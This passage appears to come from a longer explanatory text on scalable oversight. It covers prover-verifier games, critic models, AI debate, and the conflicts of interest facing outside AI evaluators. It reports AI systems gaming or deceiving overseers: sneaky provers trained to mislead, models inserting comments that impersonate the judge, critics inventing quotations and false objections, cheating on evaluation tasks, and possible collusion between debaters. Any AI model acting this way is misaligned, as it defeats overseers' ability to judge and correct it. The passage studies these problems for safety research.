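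Trębacz and colleagues keep this reviewer separate from the automated checks they use in training, where over-sensitivity is more acceptable. They warn, though, that a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may start writing overcautious or stylised code. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Training an author to be checkable

A different approach is to train the model that writes the answers so that a weak reviewer can follow its work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model only to get grade-school maths problems right. Its answers improved, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly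 twice as many errors when they judged solutions from the heavily trained model.

The game has three roles. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that a verifier finds convincing. A sneaky prover, which is the same model given a different instruction, is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing. The verifier is a much smaller model, whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, and it learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training alternates between the provers and the verifier for several rounds. Each new verifier trains partly on the sneaky solutions that fooled earlier ones, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to fool it.

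Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged its work faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as with training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone.

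The game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and contractors became worse at spotting them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this measurement comes from a flawed pilot study. They also tried a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's approval. They let each round of this training continue until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

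Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the job of writing a solution between two models. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check but keeps the same answer. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses reward for making the answer convincing. Their solver reached 57.0% accuracy alone and 56.9% with the translator, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Both methods need training problems with known answers.

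### Rewards a critic can earn without being right

Researchers have since tried several ways of rewarding critics on problems with known answers. The simplest is to reward the critic when it correctly judges whether a solution is right. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a random guess earns this reward half the time. A critic that objects to a correct line in a wrong solution also earns as much as one that finds the real mistake.

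Another method rewards the critic if the author model improves its answer after seeing the critique. In the early experiments of *Critique-RL* (2025), this made critics either too conservative, encouraging the author to leave its answers alone, or so aggressive that the author also changed correct answers to wrong ones. None of the three reward formulas tested made the critics good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

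A strong model may correct its own answer even after reading a useless critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore counts a weaker model's critique in training only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. *RefCritic* (2025) reports gains from rewarding both the critic's verdict and the resulting revision.

An author can also give in to a mistaken critic, as the cross-examined children did when they abandoned true answers. *ReCrit* (2026) treats this as a form of sycophancy and uses a reward that depends on whether answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong after the feedback. The method improved accuracy after criticism on three scientific benchmarks.

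Seeded flaws can mislead a critic too. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, trained on what its judges rewarded, learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, even though ChatGPT made such errors in practice. The same pool of contractors supplied the training ratings and judged the results. They had a written description of the known bug, so their verdicts on whether a critique caught it are fairly reliable. But they had no such reference for the critique's other claims, and they agreed less about nitpicks. An invented bug that convinced contractors during training would probably have convinced them again in the evaluation, so the true rate of invented bugs may be higher than the measured one.

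### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

The case for critics from the same model family is strongest where checking is easier than producing. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a small fraction of the computation the author model had used, and it still found a large share of the known serious bugs. A critic can also examine every answer, and it can improve whenever the author model does. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise them grew faster than the difficulty did.

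They also found that models were better at recognising a poor summary than at explaining what was wrong with it, and that this gap did not close as the models got larger. This suggests that models have relevant knowledge that they do not put into their critiques.

Models that assess their own reasoning tend to approve of it. According to *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that criticised its own maths answers at first marked 4% of them wrong, although 29% were. Training with a reward for accurate criticism raised the share it marked wrong to 21%. Even if it was right about all of these, it still missed more than a quarter of its wrong answers.

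Two other results also suggest that critics share gaps with the models they check. In the prover-verifier game, a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar verifier, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced their reviewer's computing budget, its detection rate fell faster on code from the same underlying model than on code written by people. Code authors also acted on 46% of its comments on the model's own code, compared with 53% for human code. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much, but they admit that they cannot directly measure whether the model is learning to evade its own checks.

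The critic must also help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment in which weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right answers as they did without it. Most of the gain came from a single critique, with less from the further argument in a staged debate.

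In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the work themselves much less often once they had a critic's opinion to read. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but their result suggests that anyone planning to rely on a critic could first test, with little effort, whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge still checks the work.

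Rereading an answer doesn't help an AI critic find flaws that neither it nor the model that wrote the answer can recognise. Suppose that 100 answers each contain one flaw, that the critic has a 60% chance of noticing each of 80 flaws on every reading, and that neither model would ever recognise the other 20. The critic would find about 48 flaws in one reading and 79 in five, but never more than 80. If training then rewards whatever the critic accepts, it will encourage the kinds of flaw that both models miss. Adding a second critic with an unrelated blind spot of the same size would leave only about 4 flaws that neither critic could recognise. People can look for shared blind spots by planting flaws, because they will know about a planted flaw even if both models miss it, but they can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

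## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

When a critic model objects to an answer, the model that wrote the answer usually has no chance to respond, so the judge has to spot a mistaken objection unaided. In a debate, two models answer each other's points until the judge can decide between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, in the hope that people could then supervise models that know far more than they do.

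### From question to verdict

In a debate, two models see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both models to win, and the reward is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

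In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading early might have picked the wrong place, so the debate should end only when one model can't offer anything that would change the judge's mind. The first model can't switch to Hawaii, because Bali has already beaten Alaska.

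The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards the model can give only its opening answer, because it has learned to choose answers it could defend. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a second model that predicts their verdicts can decide most of the training debates.

Unlike lawyers or the advocates in the economists' model, the debaters choose their own positions, so both are free to argue for the truth. A debater can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested this informally by having people argue over whether a photo the judge couldn't see showed a cat or a dog. If an honest player said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye, a liar might call it a blade of grass, but then there should have been more green above or below it. Each lie had to fit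 the rest of the picture, and the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

### How a dispute narrows to one fact

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,024, and the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. The right answer is 172. A debater who claims 173 has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, for example 97 up to 512 and 76 above it. Her opponent knows that the upper half contains only 75, so he challenges that half, and she has to divide it the same way. After ten halvings she has to claim that a single number, such as 1,001, is prime. The judge sees that 1,001 is 7 × 143 and rules against her. If she had said 172 at the start, her opponent would have had nothing to challenge.

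The example is a small version of one in Irving and colleagues' paper. Doubling the range adds only one halving, so a debate about the first 2^100 numbers would take 100 halvings. The debaters would need roughly 2^50 (about a quadrillion) steps to find the true count by the best method the paper cites.

To see how far this can go, replace the judge with a computer program H that never makes mistakes but has limited time. The time can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, H can solve only the relatively easy problems that computer scientists call P. If one debater gives it a proposed solution, it can also check answers that it could not have found, such as a completed sudoku, which takes it to the class NP. With two debaters, the answer to question q is yes if

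∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

In words, one debater has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever her opponent says in x₁, she has a reply x₂, and so on until the judge H says yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in many board games with a limited number of moves.

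This theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best possible statement, which may take far more computing power than any real model has, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They worry that people may reject a true conclusion because it contradicts what they already believe, and that a case built from many weak pieces of evidence is hard to debate one piece at a time.

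*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, relaxes the assumption about computing power. In its protocols, the debater with the right answer has the higher expected reward even with only a feasible amount of computation.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime number debate, the opponent could work out which half was wrong. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, where he can't. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion from steps that each look sound, without knowing which one is wrong. Her opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step fails, but he can't say which.

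Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 100 steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. If the opponent has to choose one step to challenge, it picks a sound step 99 times in 100, the judge sees that the step is sound, and the false conclusion stands. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because some honest ones also need 100 steps.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the disputed claims.

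In the 100-step example, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is, so she can't gain by disputing any particular estimate. If the estimates are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion even though nobody has found the flaw.

Under this protocol, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent uses, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer. The 100-step argument is not stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance that the whole argument holds from 37% to 90%. The guarantee may therefore not cover long chains of reasoning in which every step matters.

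A guarantee about optimal play doesn't ensure that training will produce optimal play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator games and found that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information.

### Experiments with hidden evidence

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few of its lit pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and could not fake any.

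| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debaters choosing the pixels | With debaters choosing, and the liar free to change digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Making the liar commit to one false digit in advance made a large difference. The liar succeeded most often when passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show the gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

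Later experiments used short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The judge must answer a question about a story without reading it, while the debaters have read it and can show the judge verified quotations. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary approval training, where the judge hears only one side. A judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time in both setups.

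The first attempts at debate, in 2022, failed to make human judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker models and people judge more accurately, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. The advantage shrank when judges could read the story under debate themselves, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the debaters finding the relevant passages.

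Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave weak model judges problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with no text hidden from the judges. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The two 2024 results are compatible, because a judge who lacks a fact needs only to be shown it, whereas a judge who can't follow a proof may not benefit from a debate about it.

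Nobody had trained the models in these debates to debate in front of a judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to do this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), again using stories hidden from the judge. An earlier attempt at such training had shown no significant gain.

### Judging stronger models' answers

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues was also a debate, and the critic helped weaker models judge stronger ones in three of five pairings. The judges could see everything, and the tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In those three pairings, debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than a comparison condition in which the model that wrote an answer defended it without a critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. On the programming problems, adding a second defender did not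 match the results of debate, so the benefit came from opposition and not just from more text.

In the successful pairings, judges who read the whole debate agreed 94 to 99% of the time with judges who read only the opening statements. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the extra turns let a weak judge settle hard questions. The tasks may have been too easy to need narrowing down, or the models may have been unable to use the later turns well.

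Elasky and colleagues first attributed debate's success to the critic's skill and the judge's willingness to check the critic's claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), their rewritten account, adds a mathematics task and reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

In 2025, Engels and colleagues tested how well a weaker overseer could supervise a stronger system in four games: debate, a social deduction game called Mafia, a search for hidden malicious code, and a war game. They measured the ability gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. At a given gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the gap grew.

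In nested oversight, each system supervises one that is only slightly stronger, but errors accumulate from step to step. For example, if each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, three steps in a row will all succeed only 73% of the time.

### Training with a critic

Better verdicts are useful for training only if they stay accurate while the model learns what the judge likes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is approval training in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

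One copy of the model wrote a solution, and another copy wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, its author earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the comparison condition, the judge graded the solution without a critique.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With one, it peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but it is valuable for accuracy to hold up after its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has been reached.

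Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and the judge rewarded them. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates, the model writing the solutions did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps.

Without a length limit, the critic learned to win nearly every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge mistook length for good argument. The researchers solved this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. They think training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

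Although the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, it did so often only early in training and rarely by the end. The reward should produce this behaviour, because a critic facing a correct solution gets almost no reward for conceding and loses none for raising a false objection.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. Letting the author reply raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached after a single critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

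Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a fixed critic was no better than using none. Gould and colleagues, who approximated training by picking the best of many attempts, found in 2026 that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimizing the critic as well added little. If they are right, much of the benefit comes from having a second opinion, and the opposed reward matters less. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics in 2026, the author's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the difference arose because that model could already solve most of its problems at the start.

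### Human judges and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended the statement the researchers had assigned to it.

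| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of several people after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% is unlikely to be chance, but part of it reflects a low starting point, since guessing would be right half the time. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If 92 people guessed at random, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. The study therefore gives good evidence that debate corrected mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made people more accurate than guessing. Voting produced better results, although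 the researchers calculated them from data they had already collected.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, because people ended up about equally accurate on the debated question and the related one. The evidence doesn't support this. The p-value is 1.0, and the uncertainty about the difference in accuracy runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is wide enough to be consistent with no transfer at all.

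The model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models had little room to improve, probably because they already had the relevant knowledge. They were more accurate before reading any debate than the human judges were afterwards. When the researchers used instructions to give models a true or false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

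In panels of three copies of the same model, judges who were right but outvoted gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong and outvoted did so 18% of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so a developer who uses a jury of models should probably mix them. The topics were simpler than the work that debate is meant to supervise, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them.

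### When persuasion beats truth

Debate rewards a model for convincing the judge, which helps only if it is easier to convince the judge of something true. Suppose the honest debater has an advantage a from being right, and the dishonest one has an advantage b from being more persuasive. If these combine like the scores in a reward model, the honest debater wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). If a is 1, it wins 73% of debates when b is 0, 50% when b is 1, and 27% when b is 2.

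Training can work with an unreliable judge as long as honest debaters win more often than dishonest ones. An honest strategy that wins 55% of the time earns more on average than a dishonest one, and over many debates the model learns to prefer it. If dishonest debaters win more often on a particular kind of question, such as one where the judge shares a common prejudice, training will teach the model to lie on those questions.

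Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to measure whether models debate better when they argue for what they believe. They asked four models 300 moral and contested questions, repeating each one several times and then rewording it, and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording. The models then debated the remaining 145 with a weaker model as judge. They won more often when they defended their own positions, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder. But the questions had no correct answers, and the judge gave the same verdict 78 to 86% of the time however the debate went. The debaters may have done better with their own views because the judge already shared them.

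Other results from the same experiments are less encouraging. A separate model rated debaters' arguments as clearer and more relevant when they argued against their own beliefs. In most match-ups, debaters won significantly more often when they spoke second and could answer their opponent in the same round. The strongest model, o3, won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates. Each debater argued both sides of every question, so o3's advantage must have come from skill rather than from being on the right side more often. The models also tended to change their positions when told that the judge disagreed with them.

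The same weakness could affect human judges. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than champion human debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results suggest that a skilled human could not be relied on to rebut a dishonest model, so the opponent has to be another AI system of about equal strength. Raising money doesn't show, however, that the systems can make people believe falsehoods when a capable opponent argues against them.

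A debater who is right may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned this well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

### Collusion between copies of one model

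Debaters check each other only if each is rewarded for beating the other. If developers rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, the two could tell a consistent but false story, which is one reason Irving and colleagues insist on a zero-sum reward. In the economists' model, two advocates can profit by agreeing that only one will search and then sharing the prize, but debaters with a zero-sum reward can't, because one's gain is the other's loss.

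A model might still choose not to expose its opponent's deception if it wanted something other than the reward, such as getting a harmful plan approved. This is easier to imagine when both debaters are copies of the same model, as in most of these experiments. Developers use copies because debaters need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Copies may also agree without intending to. Carro and colleagues worried in their 2026 study that debaters trained to be truthful would drift toward the same position, so they instructed each copy to keep to its assigned position.

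Training should discourage deliberate collusion, because a critic that ignores a flaw gives up reward whenever the judge would have accepted the objection. But training can reinforce a behavior only if the model sometimes does it. If a critic points out a certain kind of flaw once in 10,000 opportunities, and the training debates contain 1,000 such flaws, there is about a 90% chance that it never points one out and so is never rewarded for it.

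Kenton and colleagues ran something close to a test of collusion. With the handicapped judge in place, they told the author to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge, which meant defending those answers. During training, the author learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and its best accuracy roughly matched that of debaters with ordinary instructions. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, which made the judge less accurate. The researchers call this a mild test because the models were following an instruction rather than pursuing a goal they had acquired earlier.

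Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces its statements. This should make an intentional lie easy for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge. Access to activations would not help if two copies of a model did not try to expose each other. Using another company's model as the opponent would make a shared goal less likely, but the two models would have to be about equally capable. Developers could also check for collusion by planting errors, as researchers do when testing critic models.

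## Who pays, admits and protects outside evaluators of AI

A company that trains its models with a critic or a debate also designs the opponent, sets its reward and decides how to respond to its objections. Outside evaluators might notice what the company misses, but they usually depend on that company for pay and access. The best causal evidence of how this dependence affects evaluators' honesty comes from pollution auditors in western India.

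### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the dirtiest factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and chemists, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

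But the factory chose and paid the auditor, so it could hire someone else next time if it disliked an honest report. Wirecard likewise paid EY, its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably inventing some readings.

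Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a new two-year arrangement. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

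The researchers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors that they might. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' reports falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangement cut such reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors under the old arrangement understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new arrangement reduced that understatement by 50% to 70%.

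Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cut their emissions. Honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

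Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor could simply have pocketed a higher fee if nobody re-checked his work, and re-checks alone would have been a weak incentive while factories still rewarded leniency. A non-experimental comparison suggests that pay for accuracy also helped on its own. They estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. The best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid, so fear of losing a certificate or a place in the scheme probably mattered too.

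### When a neutral examiner is enough

The reform made auditors neutral examiners, who gained by matching the re-check whether or not it found a violation. An auditor whom the regulator paid for each violation could have inflated his readings or asked the factory for money to leave a violation out.

Neutral pay worked in Gujarat because everyone knew what to measure, others could repeat the measurements, and violations were common. Paying for accuracy becomes expensive when flaws are rare, because an evaluator who always reports that the work is sound, without checking it, will usually be right.

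Suppose a search costs an evaluator 1 and always finds a flaw if there is one. If 5% of AI models have a serious flaw, searching raises her chance of a correct verdict from 95% to 100%. A bonus for correct verdicts must therefore be at least 20 to make the search worthwhile, and she collects it on every audit. A reward for each proven flaw must also be at least 20, but she collects it on only one audit in 20.

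| Share of models with a flaw | Smallest bonus or reward that makes her search | Average cost per audit, pay for accuracy | Average cost per audit, pay per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Opposed pay is therefore much cheaper when flaws are rare, as long as the evaluator can't pass off false ones. Planting flaws is a way to keep pay neutral. If half the models she examines contain a planted flaw, a bonus of 2 is enough to make her search, and the person who planted the flaws knows the right answer. But the evaluator then has most reason to look for the kinds of flaw that people plant.

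### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

AI developers choose their outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law then in force required outside evaluation, although the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers. Evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

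The developer may also control what an evaluator can publish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and whether people could lose control of them. When it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because METR had seen sensitive information. The approved post still included an unflattering result: METR caught the model cheating on its software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI's review kept out other findings.

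METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets some of its computing power free. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. These ties are hard to avoid in a field with a few dozen organisations, where the people who know enough to test models have often worked with those who build them.

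Other conflicts are commercial. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release. Accenture's position resembles that of the audit firms that also consulted for their clients before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

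### Two researchers inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI-issued computers that never left the building.

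In three weeks the evaluators found several weaknesses in the monitoring system and a way agents might have got around some security limits. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike evaluators in some earlier work, they could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its safeguards in live use, but they did not verify the repairs.

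Nobody paid the two researchers per flaw, so the pilot is better evidence that access and expertise help than that opposed financial incentives do. Readers outside the company can check little about the pilot, because only OpenAI received the full findings and it was also the only source of evidence for the repairs.

The three outside researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face that summer had even less time. They initially had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

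### The agreements of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mother Jones describes the terms, as does the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
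| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms contain some real protections. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If a removal weakens Apollo's conclusions, Apollo may explain how. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

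Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

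Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, though developers need the kind of help it will give.

### The White House accord and the state laws

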